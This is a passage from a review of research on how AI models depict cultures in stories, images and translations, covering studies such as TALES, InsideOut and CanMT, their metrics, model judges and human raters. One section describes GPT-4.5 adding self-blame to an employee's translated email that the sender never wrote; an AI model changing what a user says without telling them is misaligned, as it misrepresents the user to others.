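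*Camellia* (2025) extended the approach to nine Asian languages and six Asian cultures and found that models again adapted poorly. People who prompt a model in the language of the place they want depicted may get a worse result than foreigners who prompt it in English.

### What Indian readers marked

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, had people in India judge whole stories rather than single filled gaps. The researchers first showed 24 people English stories by GPT-4, in focus groups and individual surveys, and sorted the complaints into seven categories.

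| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken tikka, although meat there would offend visitors |
| Unlikely scenario | The whole city of Pune is abuzz over one wedding |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee wakes a South Indian household |
| Oversimplification | A wedding in Kolkata has "rangoli", the general Indian word, where the local floor art is alpana |
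| Factual error | A desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt has the title *Phuphaji*, which belongs to an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is Father Thomas |

In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 places in India marked faults in 540 stories, each set in a place the annotator knew. The stories were in English and 13 Indian languages, and came from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Aya 32B. The annotators marked 2,925 faults, an average of 5.42 per story, and found at least one in 88% of the stories.

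Cultural inaccuracies were the most common fault in English, at 0.8 per story. They fell to 0.7 in languages with a moderate amount of online text, such as Hindi and Tamil, and to 0.4 in languages with less, such as Odia and Sindhi. Stories in those languages also mentioned fewer culture-specific items, so the decline is not evidence of better knowledge. Total faults rose by 56% in the middle group and quadrupled in the lowest, mainly because the models made more language mistakes. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more fault than stories set in cities of over a million.

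The 88% figure sounds worse than it is, because a misspelling, a plot hole or even an accurate cliché counts toward it. Bhagat and colleagues also had no stories by human writers for comparison. A novelist from Delhi writing about a small town in Odisha would presumably make some of these mistakes too.

The annotators' comments suggest that, for a reader in a small Indian town, the wrong details in a story may come from another Indian state, a source that a choice between three cultures leaves out. Few of the wrong details in the published examples look American, and many come from a better-known part of India. In one story, an Assamese woman wears a sari as her traditional dress. In another, a dish from Karnataka appears as food from Andhra, and in a third, a stringed instrument from Bengal and Bihar appears in Odisha.

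Ignorance explains only part of this. Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked faults into 1,683 questions, such as which garment Meitei women in Manipur wear to prayer services. The models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in the Indian languages. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76% of the English questions based on its own faults. Some questions were multiple choice or true-or-false, so the models could have guessed some answers, and any question directs the model to the detail that matters. Even so, the models could often have avoided the mistake, which fits the earlier finding that they pick a norm from a list more reliably than they follow it in free writing.

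### The tourist in the prompt

The seven categories don't include the narrator's stance, although one member of a focus group said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India." The 12 prompts in the main study also make stance hard to judge. One of them asks for a story in which a tourist visits a local family, meets unfamiliar traditions and learns from them. A story that explains everything to a newcomer answers that request well. If an annotator marks it as a cliché, that is partly because of the prompt.

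Several other prompts also steer toward tradition. One is about a teenager who feels cut off from their cultural roots, another about a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire, and a third about someone who returns after many years for a local festival. Only a few, such as the one that follows a character through an ordinary day, leave room for uneventful daily life. The tourist prompt can't explain the remark about the writer, because that remark came from the earlier focus groups, whose stories were about festivals, weddings, childhoods and daily lives. But the study doesn't show how often models choose an outsider's view when nobody suggests one.

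### One plot for 236 nationalities

Even a story with no wrong detail may have a plot that could take place anywhere. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, 11,800 in all. The prompt requested a "potential" Norwegian story, Ghanaian story and so on. (Without the word "potential", the model had often summarised existing novels in early tests.)

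Most of the stories share a plot. Somebody who lives in a small town, or has just returned to it from the big city, finds that the town has lost touch with its heritage. The protagonist organises a festival or another community event, and the town revives. The Norwegian stories add fjords, pine forests and a guardian spirit, and 20 of the 50 have the title "The Whispering Pines". In a Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their phones learn the traditional dances. The Palestinian stories nearly always have an olive tree. In one, soldiers advance on a group of young men with batons, and the village responds with marches, tree planting and a festival.

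Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the plot is American. It closely resembles the plots of Hallmark films, a line of gentle American television romances, but has little romance. The heroine returned to her home town in 40% of the 424 Hallmark films that the *New York Times* counted. Rettberg and Wigers contrast this plot with the best-known Norwegian folktales, in which Askeladden, the Ash Lad, leaves home, tricks his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

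Contemporary Norwegian novels would be a fairer comparison than the folktales because they show what Norwegians write now. The plot may also not be specific to any country. Developers train models to avoid violence, sex and extremism, and a story without those may drift toward festivals whatever texts the model was trained on. Rettberg and Wigers think the blandness of the Palestinian and Israeli stories probably comes from both filtering and averaging. The American stories don't represent Americans much better. Of the 50, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train", and their steam engines may seem out of place to Americans today.

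The wording of the prompt may also contribute to the similarity, a possibility Rettberg and Wigers leave open. Someone who asks for "a Norwegian story" seems to want something Norwegian about it, and heritage is an easy way to supply that. They used one cheap model and closely read only the stories for four nationalities, with samples from many others. Still, a checker who looked only at names, food and landscape would miss the repetition. These villages, whose troubles end when people return to the old ways, also fit Fabian's complaint about placing people outside the present.

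### Seventeen broken pots

A model writing about death in India might use an Indian idea of death, or it might take an American idea and add a local image such as a banyan tree. *Metaphors We Compute By* tried to tell these apart with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model completed sentences such as "Death is like ..." for five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and five countries, plus a version that named no country. Twenty completions for each combination gave 600 metaphors. The prompt included an instruction to avoid tourist clichés.

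To measure variety, the researchers turned each sentence into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the distance between every pair of sentences in a group:

d = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two lists, and sentences with the same meaning score about 0. Metaphors for death in India had the lowest average score (0.066), followed by those for death in China (0.076). Of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 described a clay pot that shatters and lets the air inside rejoin the sky. Most of the Chinese ones described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Metaphors for success in India were much more varied (0.221) and included stepwells, handloom weaving and the long training of a musician.

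The paper concludes that models often translate, restating one dominant framework in local expressions. The clay pot seems to be evidence against that, because it comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and not from an American idea. The model's mistake, which Abu-Lughod would recognise, was to use one philosophical image to represent a billion people, many of them Muslim, Christian or not much interested in philosophy. Evidence of translation would be the same underlying comparison appearing in responses for several countries, and measuring distances between whole sentences can't detect that.

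Their figures do show that the metaphors varied less when the prompt named a country than when it named none, in 24 of the 25 combinations of country and concept. The only exception was death in Japan. The narrowing also occurred for the United States, so it isn't limited to distant cultures. Some of it is unavoidable, since metaphors for one country will draw on the same places and customs. One small model produced all the metaphors, in English, and the researchers call their paper preliminary.

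### Reporters who are never from there

*InsideOut* measures whether a model writes about a culture as an outsider. Its 4,000 prompts, 400 for each of ten countries, cast the model as a reporter and ask for the full script of an interview with a local person about the country's culture. The prompts vary the person's name, age, gender and occupation. A separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then read each script and answered yes or no to whether the interviewer's language suggested someone from outside the culture.

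The benchmark has three metrics. The Cultural Externality Percentage (CEP) is the share of a country's scripts in which the reporter sounds like an outsider. The Cultural Perspective Deviation is the standard deviation of those percentages across the ten countries, so it would be zero if a model sounded equally foreign everywhere. The Cultural Alignment Gap (CAG) compares the United States with the rest:

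CAG = average CEP of the other nine countries − CEP of the United States

The reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of GPT-4o's American scripts, 42.2% of its Chinese scripts, 50.9% of its Indian scripts and 72.5% of its Papua New Guinean scripts. The average for the nine countries was 58.2%, which is 51.7 percentage points above the American figure. The other four models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had gaps between 39 and 52 points.

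Giving GPT-4o relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit did not help, so missing knowledge is probably not the main cause. The researchers then used 500 of the prompts to test fairness instructions, such as to avoid assumptions and ask open questions, and three pipelines in which the model criticises and rewrites its own script. The table shows how often GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider.

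| Method | United States | Average of the other nine | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | 0.0% | 60.6% | 60.6 |
| Fairness instructions only | 48.8% | 85.7% | 36.9 |
| One agent reviews and rewrites | 71.7% | 84.4% | 12.7 |
| A critic and a separate rewriter | 65.9% | 87.4% | 21.5 |
| Repeated rounds of criticism, planning and rewriting | 80.4% | 92.9% | 12.5 |

The paper gives the original gap as 56.3, but its percentages for individual countries work out to 60.6. On average across all five models, the single agent cut the gap by 61% and the critic with a rewriter cut it by 63%. For GPT-4o, the repeated rounds cut it by more than three quarters.

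But the gap closed because the American scripts came to sound foreign too. Scripts for the other countries also became more foreign over the repeated rounds, with India going from 40.9% to 89.1%. The pipeline is designed to do this, since its list of fairness problems includes "insider positioning" and assumed background knowledge. Someone in Zambia who wanted a Zambian-sounding reporter would be worse off after the correction.

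### Should the stance be equal?

*InsideOut* assumes that taking a consistent stance toward every culture is fair, which is doubtful for reporters. A correspondent who flies to Port Moresby, the capital of Papua New Guinea, should ask what a ceremony means, and would mislead readers by pretending to have grown up with it. Even a reporter from Port Moresby may be a stranger in the Highlands, where the languages and customs are different.

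The unequal results still matter, because Zambian journalists interview Zambians every day and nothing in the prompt indicates that the reporter comes from abroad. If the reporter nearly always sounds at home in the United States and usually sounds foreign in Zambia, the model has in effect made the reporter an American. A better test would state where the reporter comes from and check, for example, whether a Zambian reporter sounds like an insider in Lusaka and an outsider in Ohio.

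The measurement is also rough. Two human annotators who judged 100 scripts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their agreement with o4-mini, the judging model, was 0.53. Random disagreement can't produce a difference as large as that between 6.5% and 72.5%, but a systematic error could contribute if o4-mini classifies American assumptions as neutral. The percentages also may not hold for current models, because the GPT-4o version tested dates from May 2024 and the other four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

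*InsideOut* also lists the words that most distinguish each country's scripts. For China they include "piety", "dragon" and "lantern", for Papua New Guinea "headdresses", "shells" and "tribes", and for the United States "individualism" and "inclusion". Some of this is surely exoticism, but the method picks out words that are rare in the other countries' scripts, so it would favour "lantern" over "rent" even if the Chinese interviews were mostly about rent. The American list contains clichés too, including "jazz" and "melting".

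### The same story in three languages

Pictures must show details that a text can leave out, such as faces, shoes and the shape of a roof. In *A Progressive Evaluation Framework for Multicultural Analysis of Story Visualization*, Kapuriya, Hatami and Buitelaar (2025) took English captions from two collections, one of everyday photographs and one of scenes from the cartoon *The Flintstones*. They translated the captions into Hindi and Chinese and had five image models illustrate them in all three languages.

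The pictures showed both home-culture insertion and exoticism. A Chinese caption about a president produced a picture of an American president. A Hindi caption about a craft fair produced temples and a crowd of holy men, and a Chinese caption produced rides covered in red lanterns. Where the picture should have shown a parent running with a stroller, the Hindi version showed a parent leading several children, some barefoot, in a race.

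Three native speakers of each language rated the pictures from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including cultural appropriateness, visual appeal and whether the right objects were present. The table shows the averages across all five qualities for the best open model and the two commercial models.

| Model | Photographs: English | Hindi | Chinese | Cartoon: English | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
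| MuLan SDXL | 3.16 | 2.70 | 2.95 | 3.01 | 2.22 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 3.99 | 3.88 | 3.74 | 2.89 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.19 | 4.18 | 4.22 | 4.33 | 3.53 | 3.64 |

For everyday scenes, the commercial models did about equally well in all three languages, while the open model was clearly worse in Hindi. With three raters per language and 25 stories each, small differences mean little. The averages also combine scores for culture with scores for sharpness and colour.

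The cartoon scenes are a harder problem because Fred Flintstone lives in Bedrock in every language, and someone who reads about him in Hindi has not asked for the scene to be set in India. Yet Kapuriya and colleagues expect the pictures to suit the culture of the language, so a picture faithful to an American scene could lose points.

### When one remedy makes another fault worse

Correcting only home-culture insertion could easily encourage exoticism. A model that ranked every Arab dish above every Western one would get a CAMeL bias score of zero, even if all its characters ate couscous at every meal, because the score doesn't measure variety. Instructions against exoticism don't reliably work either, since the model that produced 17 broken pots had been told to avoid clichés.

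The rewritten interviews show a different conflict, in which a remedy for exoticism can make the reporter seem more foreign. In one published example, about the Japanese festival of Obon, the critic asked for questions about whether regions celebrate it differently and how it has changed over time. Those are good questions that make Japan look less uniform and timeless, but they also sound like they come from someone unfamiliar with the festival. The conflict is milder in fiction, because a narrator from Jaipur can mention that another family does things differently without asking anyone to explain.

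Caution has a drawback too, because the easiest way to avoid mistakes about a culture is to say little about it. Bhagat and colleagues counted the culture-specific items in each story, such as dishes, clothes, rituals and kinship terms, and calculated the share that was wrong.

| Model | Faults per story | Culture-specific items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
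| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama's stories had the fewest faults, but mostly because they were vague. They also had the fewest items, and Llama misrepresented about the same share of them as GPT-4.1 did. Bhagat and colleagues see a trade-off between saying too little and getting things wrong. A better model may be able to partly avoid this trade-off, since Gemini's stories had nearly twice as many items as Llama's and about half the error rate.

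Treating the number of items as a sign of cultural richness can reward stories that read like a guided tour. The prompts asked for about 1,000 words, so 87 items would come to one every 11 or 12 words. The annotators, who lived in the places described, evidently didn't read Gemini's stories that way, because they rated them the most relatable of all.

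## Does a model keep or replace foreign elements when it translates or adapts a text?

Translation is a separate test from open writing because the source fixes the content. When a model translates a Hindi story about a wedding in Jaipur, the author has already decided who is marrying and what the guests eat, but the model still has to choose how to render a word like "kachori". Anyone who reads both languages can see where the model kept a culture-specific item, where it explained one and where it replaced one.

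### Five treatments of a kachori

A translator writing for readers in Ohio has at least five options for a Hindi sentence in which Meera's mother tells the boys not to touch the kachoris.

| Treatment | English version |
|---|---|
| Keep | She told the boys not to touch the kachoris. |
| Keep with a gloss | She told the boys not to touch the kachoris, the stuffed fried pastries. |
| Neutral paraphrase | She told the boys not to touch the pastries. |
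| Nearest equivalent | She told the boys not to touch the turnovers. |
| Replace | She told the boys not to touch the cookies. |

A turnover is at least a stuffed pastry, while the cookies resemble kachoris only in being served at weddings. The translation scholar Eirlys Davies published a longer list of treatments in 2003, which Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024) used in *Translating Across Cultures* to classify models' edits. Davies calls the first three treatments preservation, addition and globalisation, and the last two localisation. The list also includes omission, transformation (turning the item into something else) and creation (adding a culture-specific item where the source had none).

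Whether an item is culture-specific depends on both cultures. Singh and colleagues point out that sausages are ordinary in the United States and Britain but still foreign in India. Replacement also loses less meaning between some cultures than others. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) gives the example of a Japanese translator who rendered a Chinese word for the underworld as the court of King Yama. Yama judges the dead in both traditions, so the Japanese reader loses little, whereas translating the word as "Hades" for an English reader would replace the Chinese underworld with a Greek one.

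### What models do when asked only to translate

*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces CanMT, a test built from novels such as *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina* and *The Great Gatsby* and their published translations. It has 1,470 sentences in 12 language directions, all into or out of English or Chinese. Each model translated the sentences under three prompts. The default prompt only asked for a translation. The "semantic" prompt told the model to stay close to the source's wording and avoid unnecessary adaptation. The "communicative" prompt told it to adapt idioms and culture-specific items so the result would read naturally.

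For most models, the default translations were more similar to the semantic ones than to the communicative ones. This held when the researchers varied how randomly the models chose words.

OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano then scored every translation from 1 to 7 on five dimensions. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Dimension | What it covers | Default score | Change with semantic prompt | Change with communicative prompt |
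|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | Whether culture-specific items mean what the author intended | 5.03 | +0.13 | −0.01 |
| Cultural adaptation | Whether those items suit the new readers | 5.17 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Functional equivalence | Whether the sentence still informs, criticises or persuades as it did | 4.90 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
| Fidelity | Whether the literal content survives | 5.10 | +0.09 | −0.16 |
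| Naturalness | Whether it reads like native writing | 4.61 | −0.09 | +0.33 |

When told to be communicative, that is, to write for the reader, GPT-4o scored a third of a point higher on naturalness but about a sixth of a point lower on fidelity. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5 14B gained slightly on fidelity as well as naturalness, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse on all five dimensions.

Wang and Di seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about defaults. They had eight models translate 500 passages of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel, into Japanese. More than 80% of the translations used a single strategy, with a clear preference for domestication, and the models often dropped the source's imagery to make the Japanese easier to read.

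Both findings could be right. Yuan and colleagues compared whole sentences, and most words in a sentence aren't culture-specific. A default translation that follows the Hindi closely but turns kachoris into cookies would still look much like the semantic version. Their measure also shows only which of two other versions the default resembles more, and both of those may domesticate. Wang and Di looked specifically at how the translations handled cultural content, but in only one pair of languages, whose shared traditions allow some domestication with almost no loss. The safest reading is that models tend to follow the source's wording, which doesn't tell us whether they keep foreign elements such as kachoris.

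### What the scores reward

CanMT's guidance pairs better translations with worse ones, and the better translation sometimes keeps the foreign element and sometimes replaces it. For contextual accuracy, it keeps the Chinese lute in "She is playing the pipa", while the worse version has a banjo. For cultural adaptation, it uses "speak of the devil" instead of a literal version of a Chinese proverb about Cao Cao, a warlord who turns up as soon as anyone mentions him. For fidelity, it converts ten *li*, a traditional unit of distance, to "about five kilometers".

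Each choice is defensible, because the pipa is an object in the scene, while the speaker of the proverb is probably not thinking about Cao Cao. But the proverb is not a fair test of whether to keep foreign elements, because the literal version ("It is truly speaking Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives") is also broken English. A fluent version can keep the name, as in "Speak of Cao Cao and he's at the door", and most readers could work out what it means.

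The scoring instructions are less favorable to such a version. For cultural adaptation, the judge must read as a target-language reader would and check that the translation fits the target culture's norms. An item left untranslated can't score above 4 on this dimension or above 2 on contextual accuracy. On the other three dimensions, any word from outside the target language limits the score to 1 or 2. Yuan and colleagues presumably wanted to catch models that leave Chinese characters in an English sentence. But "The baraat was forty minutes late" would also lose points unless the judge accepted "baraat" as English, as the guidance does with "pipa".

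Yuan and colleagues cite Venuti as the source for cultural adaptation, but he objected to adjusting foreign texts to their readers' values. The kind of translation he recommended would probably lose points on naturalness too.

The overall score is the plain average of the five dimensions, and this equal weighting also favors one approach to translation. By that average, the communicative prompt improves GPT-4o's translations by 0.07 and the semantic prompt by 0.05. If contextual accuracy and fidelity counted double, the gains for the same translations would be 0.03 and 0.07, putting the semantic prompt ahead. Anyone who ranks models by such a score has already decided how much weight to give the reader's comfort relative to the author's meaning, which is what the translators were arguing about.

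The cultural adaptation score doesn't track how much a model adapts. GPT-4o's score rose more under the prompt that discouraged adaptation. Across the 12 model versions compared, the communicative prompt raised the score for seven and lowered it for five, never by more than 0.10. The scoring instructions reward both retaining "core cultural elements" and adapting them, so a gain on one may offset a loss on the other.

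### Whose taste the judge follows

GPT-5-nano, the judge, sometimes reversed its verdict when it was also given a published translation of the sentence. One model kept *jin*, a Chinese unit of weight. Without the published translation, the judge gave this a 2 for contextual accuracy and suggested kilograms. With the published translation, which also kept *jin*, it gave a 6. Another model used "the early bird" for a Chinese saying that expresses humility by referring to a slow bird. Its score for cultural adaptation fell from 7 to 4 when the judge was given the published translation.

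Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that published translations make the scoring more reliable. For cultural adaptation, using these translations raised the agreement between the judge's ranking and people's from 0.36 to 0.39 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two professional annotators agreed with each other only at 0.42. A published translation clearly helps the judge with mistakes, such as a translation that turned *li* into miles and so more than tripled a distance. With *jin*, it mainly shows the judge what one translator preferred.

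Wang and Di relied instead on eight Chinese and eight Japanese human evaluators, half of them graduate students and half professors. Without knowing which translation was which, they gave a respected one by Ito Sohei an average of 4.27 and the models' translations an average of 3.64. But the professors and students disagreed about readability. Professors gave Ito's version 4.52 for it, while students gave it 3.70, less than they gave some of the models. In interviews, the students valued easy reading, while the professors wanted language that suited an old literary text. The Chinese evaluators often cared more about faithfulness to the source culture, and the Japanese more about what was appropriate in Japanese.

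Averaging across these groups hides their disagreement, and using a model as the judge doesn't resolve it. When Wang and Di had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score the same translations, the models' scores for individual passages had very little relation to the evaluators'.

### Knowing a rendering and not using it

Lack of knowledge explains some bad translations, but models also produce many when they can correctly answer questions about how to translate the culture-specific items. Seven open models translated sentences from CanMT and answered multiple-choice questions, written by GPT-4o, about how to translate the culture-specific items in them. Qwen2.5 72B's translations averaged 5.11 for contextual accuracy when it had answered every question about the sentence correctly and 4.52 otherwise. Even when it had answered correctly, 23% of its translations scored below 4, as did 51% of Llama 3 8B's.

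One sentence uses the word *xinyan* to say that women never change their minds once they have decided something. The model picked "stubbornness" from the four options, then translated the sentence as "Women are all heart-eyed." This is a literal translation, since the two characters mean "heart" and "eye", but it doesn't convey what the sentence means.

The test probably overstates what the models know, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time and GPT-4o was instructed to make the wrong options clearly wrong. Still, the pattern resembles the earlier result in which models worked out a user's country and then answered in the wrong units. Yuan and colleagues tried a similar remedy. They had models first list the culture-specific items, with an explanation and a suggested rendering for each, and then translate using the list. On sentences whose questions it had answered correctly,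 Qwen2.5 32B's contextual accuracy score rose from 4.89 to 5.21. Llama 3 8B did not improve, and its cultural adaptation score fell from 4.44 to 4.30, perhaps because a weak model's list contains bad advice.

### Rewriting *Friends* for India

In some tasks, the user wants foreign items replaced. Singh and colleagues had three models rewrite 1,110 dialogues from the American sitcom *Friends* for an Indian audience. The output stayed in English, so problems with a second language couldn't affect the result. Three annotators from India had marked 3,192 items as at least somewhat foreign there, such as cheesecake and Thanksgiving. The models are now several generations old, so the table is mainly useful for showing what adaptation made worse. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a higher score for stereotyping is worse.

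| Model | Foreign items changed | Localisation | Naturalness | Content preserved | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 45% | 3.53 | 4.32 | 4.56 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.8% | 4.36 | 3.97 | 4.03 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.7% | 4.44 | 4.05 | 4.27 | 1.37 |

The model that changed the least kept the most content and stereotyped the least. Skill also matters, since the larger Llama 3 model scored better than the smaller one on every measure while changing nearly as many items.

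Some of the replacements work. Wendy's, the hamburger chain, became Haldiram's, an Indian chain that sells snacks and meals. Others don't fit the line. In the show, Rachel looks at her first pay slip and asks who FICA is and why he is getting her money. FICA, an American payroll tax, became "Income Tax", which doesn't sound like a person's name, so the joke no longer works. In another dialogue, "jimmies", the sprinkles that go on ice cream, became tamarind chutney.

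The models also replaced "sexually" with "romantically" and dropped a "son of a bitch", because they were prompted to adapt offensive and taboo content. Seventeenth-century French translators treated Greek and Latin authors in much the same way, and their translations were called *belles infidèles*, beautiful but unfaithful. The prompt is based on the assumption that Indians want a cleaner sitcom. Some surely do, but that is an odd assumption about people who might choose to watch *Friends*.

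Another model, Mixtral, gave all these scores. To check them, human raters scored 100 of the dialogues, all rewritten by Llama 2, the model that had adapted the least. Mixtral's rankings agreed well with the raters' on naturalness (a tau of 0.63) and localisation (0.60), but less well on whether the content was preserved (0.39), so its score for lost content is one of the less reliable ones.

Singh and colleagues also mention work on adapting recipes and on translating Chinese menus into English. Replacement is riskier there than in a sitcom because people act on the text. A cook who can't buy an ingredient needs a substitute that cooks the same way, and a diner with an allergy needs to know what is in the dish.

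### An apology the sender didn't write

Adaptation can also change what a person appears to have said. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five emails into Japanese. American employees had written the emails as messages to a supervisor, for example to ask for more time or turn down an invitation to a work event.

When asked only to translate the emails, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added a respectful suffix, *-san* or *-sama*. When the prompt mentioned that the supervisor was Japanese and asked for suitable language, the model used surnames instead. When the prompt also explained Japanese business etiquette, the model used the supervisor's job title and signed with the sender's full name. Only the second prompt tests much cultural knowledge, because the third supplied the rules. None of the prompts made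 the emails consistently less direct, although Japanese employees would usually be less direct with a superior.

In the email asking for more time, the sender blamed an outdated dashboard. Under the most detailed prompt, the Japanese version added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues count this as a successful adaptation because Japanese subordinates often belittle themselves before asking for something. A Japanese supervisor may well read it as ordinary politeness. But the sender, who presumably can't read the translation, has now accepted blame in writing for something the original attributed to the dashboard. This may be a good translation by Nida's standard of equal effect, but few employees would want a colleague to translate their email that way without asking.

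A Japanese research assistant and the lead author, who specializes in how cultures use language, identified these patterns. The researchers also had 50 native speakers rate the tone, and concluded that tailored prompts can improve cultural fit.

### Selling cheese in fifteen languages

In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate five English marketing emails for use in a named country. Five native speakers in each of 15 places then judged the translations as customers, rating them from 0 for serious failures to 3 for nearly perfect. The average was 1.68, between "imperfect but not terrible" and "mostly good with small issues". GPT-5 scored highest, with 2.10.

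The raters also scored particular phrases. Holidays averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts, such as "koozies" (sleeves that keep a can cold), averaged 2.19. Idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. The studies of novels found a similar pattern. In CanMT, place names and natural features were the easiest items, and idioms and other figures of speech were the hardest. When a narrator remarked that his father had always thought him beyond remedy, one model translated this as "I was raised without medicine, my mother said."

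Puns are hard to translate partly because most of the five treatments don't work on them. A shop selling cheese for Valentine's Day asks, "Will you brie mine?" The original phrase would mean nothing in most languages, a gloss would spoil the joke, and a paraphrase would remove it. The translator has to invent a new pun, preferably one about cheese.

The high score for holidays doesn't rule out misleading translations. One email advertises swimwear for Labor Day, which Americans celebrate in early September, but Pakistan celebrates its Labour Day on 1 May. An Urdu translation can name the holiday correctly and still put the sale in the wrong season.

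Models sometimes left phrases in English, most often idioms. Van Doren and colleagues recorded these phrases separately and left them out of the average scores, so the averages don't show whether customers minded the English. Some customers might not mind, since advertisers in many countries use English on purpose. The raters also differed from customers because they read the English original as well as the translation. They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Van Doren and colleagues work for Appen, a company that sells training data, and they recommend more culturally informed training data. This may help, but they didn't test it.

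### Why translation and open writing can differ

A model might keep the kachoris when it translates a Hindi story but add a maid of honor when it writes its own story about a wedding in Jaipur. The same process can produce both results. In translation, the whole source text helps determine each word's probability, so the Hindi word for kachoris makes "kachoris" or "pastries" much more probable in the English. A request for a new story supplies only a few words, so the probabilities depend more on what the model has learned about how stories describe weddings.

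Training probably adds to the difference. Tenzer and colleagues suggest that developers train models toward overlap with existing translations, which favours literal versions. They also point to models' tendency to follow the culture of the prompt's language, as with the English and Chinese prompts described earlier. If they are right, a model can stay faithful to the source without any particular regard for its culture, because it only has to reproduce the text it is given. The same habit would also explain the heart-eyed women.

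In their own emails, the source was American, so it's unclear whether a model that kept the supervisor's first name was following the text or defaulting to American culture. The mistake with *li* is clearer evidence of a default, because the source specified the distance and the model still used "miles", the more familiar word in English. A model may also add details where the source omits something the new language requires. Japanese often omits the subject of a sentence, for instance, so a translator into English may have to decide whether a doctor is "he" or "she".

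None of these studies had the same model translate a scene and also write it from scratch. A direct test could give a model a full Hindi account of a wedding in Jaipur, then shorter and shorter summaries of it, and ask each time for the scene in English. If the model keeps the kachoris because the source text mentions them, they should start to disappear as the summaries leave them out, and whatever food the model puts in their place would show its default.

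## Who can judge whether a culture has been rendered on its own terms?

People from Jaipur are the obvious candidates to judge whether a story renders the city on its own terms, just as Indian annotators marked the faults in models' stories about places they knew. But they may disagree about what is accurate, typical and flattering. Suppose three of them read about Meera's wedding. One says that a baraat is often forty minutes late. Another says that this happens, but not in families like Meera's. The third agrees that it happens but wishes the story had left it out, because Americans already think Indians are never on time.

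Researchers have tried several ways of turning such reactions into a verdict on a model, mostly using pictures rather than stories.

### What a check for the right objects misses

Many automatic tests of cultural pictures check whether the pictures contain the right things. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) call such tests thin, borrowing Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description. They held workshops with 37 people: 11 in Pakistan, 11 in Sri Lanka and 15 in India. Each participant first worked alone, writing prompts about their own surroundings, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore, and commenting on the resulting pictures. The groups then met for about four hours. The researchers deliberately didn't define a "good" representation.

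They sorted the participants' judgments into five dimensions:

| Dimension | Example of an objection |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure, has the wrong form |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never include a beach |
| Specificity | Women in Pakistan wear long dresses and hijabs in a more Arab style |
| Coherence | Women at a press club wear jewellery as if at a picnic, though women go there to protest |
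| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard |

A check for correct objects would catch the tower, and might catch the missing beaches if someone had listed them. It would find no error in the press club, because the building and the jewellery are both real. The beards are even harder to catch. Many Pakistani men have one, so no single picture is wrong, and the fault appears only across the whole set and in how foreigners will interpret it.

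Participants often couldn't explain what was wrong with a picture and said it had a "vibe". This gives reason to doubt that a checklist could be complete, but it also makes their judgments hard to check. In another study, a Swiss participant who found all the pictures "off" wondered whether she was biased because she knew a model had made them.

Qadri and colleagues would keep thin checks for things like towers. For the rest, they propose that developers work out with each community what to measure, and that evaluators discuss pictures together as well as score them alone. They concede that this takes time and doesn't scale well. Developers will probably also want a number for comparing two models, which this approach doesn't produce.

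### The standard breakfast

In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) planned to build a benchmark from a long list of cultural elements, but their participants persuaded them to drop the plan. The project involved 59 people from 19 countries, 34 of whom joined online workshops and made pictures with Google's Gemini. Requests for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs, and most participants objected. Some accepted that a vague request needs a default, but said it shouldn't always be a Western one.

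They suggested that a model could offer several pictures from different settings and let the user choose. It could also use the user's location, or admit that it doesn't know. A model that has never learned what canjeero (a Somali flatbread) looks like should say so instead of drawing chapati or Ethiopian injera.

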